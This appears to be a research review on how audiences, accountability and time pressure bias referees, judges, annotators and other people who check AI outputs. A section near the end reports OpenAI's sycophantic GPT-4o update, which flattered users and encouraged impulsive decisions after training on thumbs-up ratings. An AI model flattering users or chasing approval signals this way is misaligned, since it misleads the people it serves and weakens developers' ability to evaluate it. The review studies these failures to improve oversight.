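Cue use changes p rather than the threshold. Suppose the referee's view of a tackle leaves him with even odds that it was a foul, and then the crowd roars. If crowds roar twice as often at fouls as at fair tackles, the odds become two to one and p rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The referee is right to use the roar this way if the crowd is impartial. But a crowd that roars at every tackle by a visitor provides no information about whether the tackle was a foul, so p should stay at 0.50. A referee who trusts the noise anyway will penalise visitors too often, even though he honestly reports what he believes.

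Stress makes the referee's estimate of p less reliable. Stress alone causes more mistakes in both directions, so something else must make them favour the home side.

| Explanation | What the crowd changes | What researchers should find | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue use | The official's belief about what happened | Bias when officials hear the noise, even if the crowd never learns their verdict | Block the noise, or teach officials how little it tells them |
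| Approval-seeking | The cost of an unpopular call | Bias when the crowd will learn the verdict, even if officials cannot hear it | Keep individual verdicts private, or protect officials from reprisals |
| Stress | The official's ability to tell fouls from fair challenges | Lower sensitivity, especially in anxious officials | Train officials under pressure, or give them more time |

Officials' private accounts could also help to separate cue use from approval-seeking. In an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. An official who had sought approval might later admit that the home player committed a foul, whereas one who had trusted the noise would stand by the decision. After the match at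 Wimbledon, Helwerth reportedly said he had seen that the ball was out, which would fit approval-seeking, though he may have seen the replays by then. Tetlock adds that people often shift without noticing, so private answers wouldn't settle every case.

### Challenges on videotape

Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) ran the best-known experiment on crowd noise, reported in *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*. They showed 40 qualified referees from North Staffordshire, England, 47 challenges from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. They randomly assigned 22 referees to hear the crowd and 18 to watch in silence. The tape stopped after each challenge, just before the match referee's decision became visible, and the participants had six seconds to write down their verdict.

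| Average number of the 47 challenges judged to be | With crowd noise | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| A foul by a home player | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| A foul by a visiting player | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Referees who heard the crowd gave 15.5% fewer fouls against the home side than those who didn't. The small rise in fouls against the visitors could easily be due to chance. The noise affected experienced referees no less than new ones, though a group of 40 is too small to rule out a difference.

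The clearest effect of the noise was to double the number of uncertain verdicts. In a real match, an unsure referee usually lets play continue, which helps whichever player made the challenge. If noise had simply made referees less sure about everything, visitors should have benefited too, but the number of fouls against them didn't fall. Nevill and colleagues suggest that referees avoided decisions the crowd would have hated, and also that they gave the noise too much weight as evidence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

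The referees heard a recorded crowd, which couldn't react to their decisions, so they had nothing to gain by pleasing it. This counts against deliberate approval-seeking, but they may still have acted from habit if years of real matches had taught them to avoid certain calls.

The result for home fouls only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, although Nevill and colleagues call the effect dramatic. Their analysis adjusted for the referees' years of experience but not for other differences in strictness, so part of the 15.5% may reflect which referees happened to be in which group. Those differences were probably large, since the referees did not all agree on any of the 47 challenges.

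Myers (2014), in *Achieving external validity in home advantage research*, raises two further objections. First, all the challenges came from one match, so the effect might be peculiar to Liverpool or to that day's crowd. Liverpool's fame alone can't explain the result, because both groups watched the same players, but noise might matter more when the home side is the bigger club. Second, the referees sat in a comfortable room and their decisions had no consequences. Against this, Nevill and colleagues reported that the verdicts of the group that heard the noise closely matched those of the match referee, who had made his decisions in front of the same crowd. This agreement is some reassurance, but it involves only one match referee.

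### Noise as evidence

Unkelbach and Memmert (2010), in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, argue that referees have good reason to listen to the crowd. Crowds tend to be louder when a foul is worse, so referees learn that noise helps them judge how bad a foul is. The noise misleads them only because most of the crowd supports one side.

Unkelbach and Memmert tested the idea by showing referees fouls from 56 matches, so the objection about Liverpool did not apply. They varied the crowd's noise level instead of comparing noise with silence, because referees seldom work in silence. Louder noise led referees to give more yellow cards. According to Myers, the extra cards went to visiting players, whereas Nevill and colleagues had found that referees were more lenient towards the home side.

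The experiment doesn't establish the claim by Human Kinetics (2010), the journal's publisher, that the explanation is this reaction to noise and not bias or prejudice among officials. It shows that volume affects cards, as cue use predicts, but loud noise could also make referees anxious or remind them of what a crowd can do to them. Unkelbach and Memmert accept that a wish to please may play some part.

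An experiment without a crowd better supports the idea that officials use noise as a cue. Lex and colleagues (2014) showed experienced referees clips of tackles, either silent or with the cries of the player who might have been fouled. The cries didn't affect whether referees saw a foul, but when they did see one, they showed more yellow cards if they had heard the player cry out. The referees presumably had little wish to please a stranger in a video, so they were probably treating the cry as a sign of how bad the foul was.

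Real matches show a similar division between fouls and cards. *How the home crowd affects football referees' decisions* (Jarrett, 2016) describes a study by Andrés Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues of 2,651 matches in Spain's top division between 2002 and 2010. Referees called as many fouls against home sides as against visitors, but they gave the visitors more cards, especially when the crowd was large. Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues suggest that referees blow the whistle almost automatically, and that the noise influences them during the pause when they decide how serious the foul was. However, the study had no independent measure of seriousness, so the visitors' fouls may have been worse.

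If they are right, the videotape result is less of an exception than it seems. The North Staffordshire referees had six seconds to think about each challenge instead of having to whistle at once, so even their decisions about fouls may have been more like decisions about cards.

### Boxing judges in headphones

Researchers were able to test the effect of noise at real Thai boxing (Muay Thai) contests because the judges sit still at the ringside and don't need to talk to anyone, so they can wear headphones while scoring. Myers and Balmer (2012), in *The Impact of Crowd Noise on Officiating in Muay Thai*, recruited 17 qualified judges for 30 bouts with a clear home fighter, in front of crowds of 500 to 3,000. Four judges scored each bout. Two of them, chosen at random, wore noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise, and the others heard the crowd. The judges knew their scores would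 decide the results.

In each of the five rounds, a judge gives the winner ten points and the loser usually nine, so a point is normally worth one round. Judges who heard the crowd scored the home fighter 0.53 points higher, relative to the opponent, than judges in headphones. The 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 1.0, so noise probably has some effect, but its size is uncertain.

A half-point shift can change the verdict only in a close bout, and Myers and Balmer found that 32 of the 120 scores were close enough. In four of the 30 bouts, the judges who heard the crowd chose the home fighter while those in headphones chose the visitor. The opposite split never occurred. All four splits would favor the home fighter by chance one time in 16, so they are weaker evidence than the average difference in points. Less experienced judges had scored three of those four bouts.

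Myers and Balmer think the judges probably conformed to the crowd, since unpopular verdicts bring public criticism, including on internet forums. But they admit that judges may instead have used the noise as information, and their experiment arguably favours this explanation. The judges in headphones could still see the crowd, usually knew who the local fighter was, and would face the same forums afterwards. If fear of criticism had caused the bias, much of it should have remained when the sound was removed. Instead, these judges gave home fighters an average lead of only 0.14 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

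This argument isn't conclusive. Nobody knows what the right scores were, so a lead of 0.14 points doesn't prove that the judges in headphones were unbiased. Jeering may also make disapproval harder to ignore when an official is deciding. And the headphones blocked the sound of the blows as well as the crowd noise, though it is hard to see why that would hurt home fighters in particular.

A better experiment would vary the noise and the publicity separately. Some judges would hear the crowd but know their scores would stay secret, and others would hear nothing but know an announcer would read out their scores. None of the experiments described here did this, so approval-seeking still has the least direct support of the explanations. This is mainly because it is the hardest to test with a recorded crowd.

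### Anxious officials

Balmer, Nevill and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of crowd noise on soccer refereeing consistency in soccer*, used the Liverpool tape again to test whether stress explains the bias. Each of the 26 participants judged the challenges with and without crowd noise. They also completed an anxiety questionnaire, and the researchers measured their mental effort through self-reports and physiological recordings. The participants again favoured the home side. Those whose anxiety and effort rose most with the noise tended to be the most biased, and the two measures together accounted for 36% of the variation in bias between participants.

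Balmer and colleagues conclude that referees coped with the strain by giving the more popular decision. If so, stress and approval-seeking are two steps in one process, in which the noise makes the referee anxious and the popular call relieves the anxiety. But the evidence for this sequence is a correlation among 26 people. Referees who found the challenges harder to judge might have tried harder, worried more and relied more on the noise, without any wish to be popular.

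None of these experiments measured whether noise makes referees worse at telling fouls from fair challenges, because none had correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Sors, Tomé Lourido and colleagues (2019), in *Pressing Crowd Noise Impairs the Ability of Anxious Basketball Referees*, established correct answers by having three referee instructors choose clips of ten fouls and ten fair contacts on which they all agreed. Thirty Italian basketball referees then judged every clip twice, once with the sound of a calm crowd and once with drumming followed by screams just after the contact. The referees didn't know which team was at home.

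| Average sensitivity (d′) | Calm crowd | Screaming crowd |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 less anxious referees | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| The 15 more anxious referees | 1.04 | 0.73 |

The two changes cancelled out, so the noise had no effect on the referees as a whole. Only the fall among anxious referees was statistically significant. Some people may well concentrate better under pressure, but this experiment can't confirm it.

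Sors and colleagues say that the anxious referees may have relied more on the noise, choked, or both. Choking seems more likely. The screams followed fouls and fair contacts alike, so a referee who took them as a sign of a foul would have penalised more contacts of both kinds. That would mainly move the decision threshold and leave sensitivity about the same, but the anxious referees' sensitivity fell by nearly a third. The experiment had only 15 referees in each group, so other researchers would need to repeat it before a league relied on the result.

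This kind of stress can't explain home bias by itself, but it may still matter in AI oversight, where an anxious overseer might make the same mistakes as a tired one.

### When an audience improves judgement

Audiences don't always make judgement worse. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgement to other people accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when it reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve it, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe that the audience is well informed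 and cares about accuracy.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why the audience's views matter. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to remain anonymous. The rest expected to justify them to another participant, whom the researchers either described as liberal or conservative or did not describe. Participants also wrote down their thoughts, either before or after stating their positions. Trained scorers rated from 1 to 7 how far these thoughts recognised and connected competing considerations.

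| Expected listener | Complexity of thoughts written before stating a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards | Position stated after writing (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their own views towards the listener's. Those who didn't know them thought in more complex ways, apparently to prepare for possible objections. But participants who had already stated a position and expected to defend it thought in simpler and more one-sided ways than anonymous participants.

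Participants conformed only when they had written down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be a quick way of avoiding effort. The participants seem to have imagined the listener's point of view and partly adopted it. Giving people more time may therefore not stop them from conforming to an audience whose wishes they know. However, the experiment measured complexity rather than accuracy, and its questions had no right answers.

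A home crowd meets almost none of the conditions under which an audience improves judgement. The referee knows exactly what the crowd wants, and the crowd cares about accuracy mainly when it helps its own side. An experienced colleague who will later ask the referee to explain a decision is a better audience, provided the referee can't guess the colleague's opinion. The kind of audience matters for professionals outside sport too. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The experiment found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

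An audience's effect also depends on what it judges. Under outcome accountability, people answer for whether their decision turned out right, while under process accountability they answer for how they reached it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. For example, it makes people more accurate at estimating probabilities and less inclined to persist with a failing investment. One proposed reason is that answering for results makes people so stressed that their thinking becomes rigid, whereas people who answer for their method feel safe as long as they can defend it.

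Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments on process, participants did not know which methods the evaluator approved of. This may have made them think harder, as people do when they don't know their listener's views. Real employers usually have official procedures, and staff who are held accountable for following them may follow even bad ones.

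Later evidence is mixed. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between people who answered for the process and people who answered for the outcome. Process accountability worked better on simple tasks, and outcome accountability on complex ones. But only three of the tasks counted as simple, and one of those was inventing ideas for products, so the evidence for this distinction is weak. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasting, found that people who answered for both process and outcome made more accurate forecasts than people who answered for process alone.

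Raters' preferences often have no known outcome to be judged against, so an employer may be able to compare them only with another person's preferences. Raters who learn what that person likes know their audience's views, which is the condition that produced conformity in the experiment on political opinions. An employer could instead tell raters before they start that they will have to explain their choices to a reviewer whose preference they don't know.

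## How does being watched change people's judgement of AI outputs?

When people make decisions with an AI's help, an observer may see how often they took its advice as well as how often they were right. Nearly always agreeing with the AI may make them look lazy or unsure, while seldom agreeing may make them look stubborn. Worrying about how they look could therefore push people away from the AI's answer or towards it. Researchers have found signs of both, but the evidence that it pushes people away comes from better experiments.

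### Annotators and an evaluator

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance data annotators, who label images or text for training AI models, through Upwork. Each worker sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. After each choice, the screen showed an AI's recommendation. If it differed from the worker's answer, the worker could only keep that answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

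The job paid $10, and the workers knew that about 30% of them would get a second job at double the rate, partly on the advice of a human resources specialist. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. For the first group, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were correct. For the second, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group was treated like the second, except that its workers also learned that Almog had assured the specialist of their good records.

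A worker who trusted those instructions had no reason to avoid the AI. Yet workers whose AI use was visible switched less often and made more mistakes. The table combines the two visible groups, which behaved almost identically.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
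| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers in the visible groups spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but their first answers were not significantly better, and they didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog checked the second point by taking the hidden group's data and cancelling 14% of its switches to the AI's answer at random. The accuracy that workers gained from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible groups' gain of 20.3. Being watched therefore had about the same effect on accuracy as overruling the AI at random a little more often.

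This experiment isolates approval-seeking better than the crowd-noise experiments in sport, because the HR specialist would see the workers' results but told them nothing about the photographs. Cue use therefore can't explain the finding. Stress probably doesn't explain it either, since it should have made the first answers worse. But the specialist looked at the results only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when someone reacts immediately.

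### What the workers feared

Almog wanted to find out what workers thought their AI use would reveal about them. He let each worker choose one of three compliments for an employer to include in their public Upwork feedback: that they worked hard, that they were skilled, or that they had confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the visible groups also learned that the feedback would state whether they had used the AI more or less than average. If people choose the compliment that best offsets the harm to their reputation, their choices show what harm they expect.

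Among workers whose AI use was hidden, 57.3% chose effort and only 11.9% chose confidence in their judgement. In the groups whose AI use was visible, 25.8% chose confidence, though effort was still the most common choice. Almog concludes that workers feared looking unsure of themselves. In a later questionnaire, 284 of the workers rated confidence as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important when working with AI.

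The method has a weakness. Almog's instructions reminded workers in the visible groups that heavy AI use might worry future employers, and said that the compliment could help with this. The instructions therefore supplied some of the worry, though not the choice of confidence over skill or effort. (Almog left the information on AI use out of the published feedback after about 30% of the workers objected to it.)

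Reassuring the specialist about the workers' records made no difference. Almog had expected it to help, because an evaluator who already knows that someone is good should draw fewer conclusions from their AI use. But many workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. The message may therefore have made workers worry less about how their AI use would look, but more about falling short of expectations. A long working relationship might work better than a sentence in the instructions.

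The workers' fear was reasonable, at least if the specialist thought as they did. Almog asked 93 of the workers he rehired from the visible groups to score 20 profiles of other returning workers. He paid them partly according to how many correct answers a matched partner then gave, and they were more likely to be matched with someone they had scored highly. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The effect of AI use was statistically significant for 70 of the 93 evaluators, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for more AI use.

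These evaluators may have had a sensible reason, because if two people have the same final accuracy, the one who needed less help is probably more accurate without it. But both would have the same help in the second job, so accuracy without help should have mattered much less than the evaluators' scores implied. The evaluators had also just done a job in which Almog made AI use visible, which may have suggested that AI use mattered.

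Almog's model turns the penalty into a decision threshold. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ the probability that the AI is right, and λ the penalty for each extra switch, measured in units of accuracy. A worker who wants the highest score should switch when

p < κ − λ

With no penalty and κ = 0.85, workers should switch to the AI's answer unless they are at least 85% sure of their own. If the specialist penalised AI use as heavily as the workers did, λ would be 0.36 and the threshold would fall to 49%. A worker who was between 49% and 85% sure would then do better with the specialist by keeping their own answer, even though it was more likely to be wrong than the AI's. The extra penalty for an unpopular call has the same effect on a referee.

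### A stranger on a video call

The Upwork workers may only have been protecting their chance of a second job. Almog (2025) removed that motive in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. He gave the same kind of task to 220 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct, and nobody's opinion of them could affect their pay.

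Everyone had to join a short video call at the end, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew in advance that he would also compare their AI use with the average. Both groups would meet the same stranger, so the difference between them comes from what he would discuss.

Participants who expected the comparison followed the AI on 39.5% of images, compared with 44% in the other group, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Before the call, 42 of the 110 said they felt uncomfortable about it, as did 27 of 110 in the other group. They were also less likely to say they had used the AI well, so some may have known they were holding back from following it.

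Almog estimates that the extra answers these participants kept were right only about 25% of the time, assuming that the AI would have been right in 85% of those cases. The AI was probably right less than 85% of the time when it disagreed with a participant, because cases where both agree tend to be the easy ones. If so, the extra answers they kept were right even less often than he estimates.

In this experiment, only the non-white participants changed their behaviour. Almog suggests that minorities may be more vulnerable to this kind of pressure. But there was no such difference in his Upwork experiment, which had twice as many people, so the result may well have been due to chance. The main effect is more likely to be real, since it was nearly the same size in both experiments.

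### When an audience favours the machine

Research on American courts suggests that an audience can also make people follow an algorithm more. In Kentucky, a court employee calls a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to be released. Court staff rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, using a points checklist much simpler than modern AI. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

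*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The data cover about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, and risk was calculated the same way throughout. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail, although 90% had a low or moderate risk rating. After it, release without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants.

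The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. Some of the increase could therefore come from judges seeing the rating for the first time. After allowing for this, for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% rise to the recommendation itself.

A judge who already knew the rating learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright therefore argues that it changed what a mistake would cost the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, people blame the judge, but a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that made it. In a simplified version of Albright's model, q is the probability of misconduct, B is the blame if it happens, and D is the cost to the judge of demanding money bail. The judge releases the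 defendant without bail if

q × B < D

For example, if D = 2 and B = 10, the judge releases defendants whose risk is below 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 40%, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

The evidence for this reputational cover is indirect, because Albright didn't measure blame. Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people, and of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after bail was set at a low amount that didn't match the risk assessment. But Kentucky's judges may have done what the legislature wanted, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason. In an undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which fits all of these explanations. The Kentucky effect may also be unusually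 large. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent.

Elections provide a more direct test of public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The study followed these changes quarter by quarter. It also tracked the defendants' risk scores and charges, since a change in the cases could have produced the same pattern.

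The judges may not have been paying more attention to the algorithm. For a high-risk defendant, following the recommendation and being tough on crime lead to the same decision, so a judge who ignored the algorithm but feared voters would appear to be following it. Almog also points out that an election both makes judges more visible and raises the stakes for them, so the study can't isolate the effect of image concerns.

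Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct, so the scrutiny didn't noticeably improve decisions. In principle it could have, because Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

| Who is judging? | What they may expect from the audience | Change in agreement with the machine |
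|---|---|---|
| Annotators (Almog) | Respect for confidence in one's own judgement | Less |
| Kentucky judges (Albright) | Less blame for a mistake that the state recommended | More |
| Judges before an election (Angelova and colleagues) | Anger at the release of a dangerous defendant | More, when the algorithm advises detention |

The annotators and the judges probably differ because their audiences punish different things. One wrong label does an annotator little harm, so the impression left by frequent switching matters more. But a judge can lose the next election if a single released defendant commits a violent crime, and a recommendation offers some protection against that. If this is right, a hospital doctor might rely less on an AI in front of colleagues who admire independent judgement, and more when expecting a lawsuit.

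People's beliefs about what an audience wants can also change. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites Bogard and Shu (2022), who found that people's aversion to algorithms could be reversed when the social norm favoured using them. Its own online experiment suggests that people imitate the norm largely to avoid regret. Almog gives a workplace example from Grimon and Mills (2025), in which child-protection workers made better decisions with an AI tool. Their managers had encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, which may have removed the stigma of using it, but the workers had also received training. However, an approving audience may also encourage overreliance on AI.

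### In front of the person affected

The annotators and judges answered to people who would review their decisions later, whereas a doctor may have to judge an AI's suggestion while the patient waits. Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026), in *The Interviewer's Perspective*, studied a milder version of this. They asked 18 people experienced in research interviews to conduct three short video interviews each. The first was without AI. In the other two, an AI listened and suggested follow-up questions, either as keywords when the interviewer asked for them or as complete sentences that appeared automatically. The interviewee couldn't see the suggestions. She was a trained research assistant, although the interviewers believed she was an ordinary participant.

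The AI took about two to three seconds on average to respond, and the interviewers found this wait surprisingly hard to bear. They worried that the silence looked awkward or made them seem inattentive. One described pressing buttons and reading while "trying not to be super awkward", because the interviewee had no idea what she was waiting for. Good suggestions could be more of a burden than bad ones, because interviewers could dismiss a bad one at once but had to compare a good one with their own idea while the interviewee waited.

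An audience in the room may therefore lead people to spend less time judging rather than push their judgement in one direction. An interviewer can avoid an awkward pause by ignoring the suggestion or by reading it out without much thought. In the study, some suggestions went unused because the conversation had moved on, and one interviewer found it reassuring that she could read out the sentence on the screen if she panicked.

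The other person's presence can also improve the judgement. One interviewer said she would ignore the AI's suggestion to press further if the interviewee looked upset. The interviewee's face was a helpful cue because it gave her information that the AI, which worked from the transcript, did not have.

Some interviewers felt judged by the AI itself when it told them to move on or seemed to assess their questions. One compared the experience to suddenly sitting an exam. Another said he would feel less guilty if a question suggested by the AI went badly. This resembles the protection from blame that Albright thinks recommendations give judges, but here the AI would ease his guilt without protecting his reputation, since the interviewee didn't know it was there.

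The study explored experiences and didn't measure whether the interviewers judged the suggestions well. They asked about nine or ten follow-up questions per interview with the AI, compared with six without it. But the interview without AI always came first, so they may have asked more questions later because they had become more comfortable with the interviewee. They also knew that they wouldn't have to analyse the answers, which lowered the stakes.

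Searches found no experiment in which raters scored AI outputs in front of a live audience, or in which an overseer had to accept or reject an AI's advice while the affected person could see both the advice and the decision. The claim that a watching patient or client would sway an overseer therefore still rests on the analogy with referees.

### Crowds that arrive as numbers

Raters who never meet an audience may still see other people's scores. The influence of those scores is hard to study because a good answer attracts good scores anyway. If later votes agree with earlier ones, the voters may have copied each other, or they may all have noticed the same quality. To tell which happened, researchers have to change the early scores at random (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

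In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a website where people vote on news articles and on each other's comments. They gave some comments a single positive vote, gave others a single negative vote, and left the rest alone. The positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average. Aral writes in *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that the effect persisted over five months. Comments given the positive vote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average was 1.9.

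Undeserved negative votes drew more negative votes, but they drew even more positive ones from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Unlike undeserved positive votes, whose effect kept growing, the negative votes did no lasting harm because the two reactions cancelled out.

The extra votes increased turnout, but Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted different kinds of voters, such as people who were going to be positive anyway, and at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. That fits cue use, in which people treat a score as a hint about quality. Approval-seeking may also have contributed, because friends of a comment's author were quicker to join in praise of the comment and to counter criticism of it.

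Herding of this kind would be a problem for preference training, because raters who copy each other share their errors. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, their average score is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 100 raters and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about nine. A developer who showed raters each other's scores could therefore pay for 100 opinions and get the value of nine. However, the experiment is more than a decade old and involved volunteers voting on comments. No repeat of it with raters of AI outputs came to light, and paid raters with instructions to follow may be harder to sway.

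### OpenAI and the GPT-4o update

A chatbot's users can also influence the people who decide whether to release it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

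OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable user results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

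The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B tests also counted these ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing that the model was winning users' approval in the wrong way.

OpenAI's mistake looks more like that of a referee who trusts the crowd's noise too much than that of one who fears the crowd. Suppose that an update is equally likely to be good or sycophantic, and that users would like 80% of good updates and 70% of sycophantic ones. Learning that users like the update would then raise the probability that it is good only from 50% to 53%. Even a vague complaint from a few experts could outweigh the users' approval, if experts seldom complain about good updates.

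OpenAI is explaining its own failure here, and its explanation doesn't show whether anyone felt pressure to agree with the numbers. A wish to please customers may have contributed. A deadline may have too, and deadlines can also cut safety testing short. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests look good, but it hasn't said how much unease among testers would be enough to block one.

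## What do deadlines and workload do to people who check AI outputs?

A person with too little time to check an AI's output may lose sensitivity, meaning they become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. They may also fall back on a default, such as accepting the AI's suggestion or clicking the approve button. Or they may run out of time while still in doubt, when slight pressure from someone else can decide their verdict.

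Haste may let disapproval change more verdicts by leaving more cases in doubt. This is an inference from the threshold model of a referee's doubtful call, in which disapproval changes only verdicts that were already close. If haste leaves 30 of 100 cases close instead of 10, the same disapproval would change 30 verdicts instead of 10. None of the experiments described here combined a deadline with an audience, but several measured accuracy and reliance on a default.

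### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

Before some genetic tests for cancer, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because the test may miss a mutation if there are too few. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, saw a working AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

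When the experts worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points without the countdown to 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points. The AI's help may therefore have reduced the harm of hurrying, but the study was too small to confirm this.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI. If I is an expert's estimate alone, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final answer, then

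reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Experts score 0 if they keep their own estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's estimate. An expert who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

Part of that rise may come from the measure itself. An expert who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would still score above zero, and hurried estimates probably vary more. Relying more on the AI may also have been sensible, since the experts made smaller errors with it than without it.

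For an overseer, whether the AI turns right decisions into wrong ones matters more than the average error. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of test. The AI's wrong advice changed 38 of the 560 estimates (about 7%) from right to wrong, and its correct advice changed 29 from wrong to right. So although the AI reduced the average error, following its advice introduced slightly more mistakes at the 25% line than it corrected.

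There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown. The estimates that the AI made worse were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down on each one.

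### Thirty seconds to solve a puzzle

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult a chatbot, whereas the pathologists had no choice about seeing the AI's estimate. Participants worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. The researchers made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting one on the others. In one experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit.

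| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the chatbot was unavailable | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers when it was available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed its advice when the advice was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its advice when the advice was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The last two rows cover only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot. They did so about half the time in both groups.

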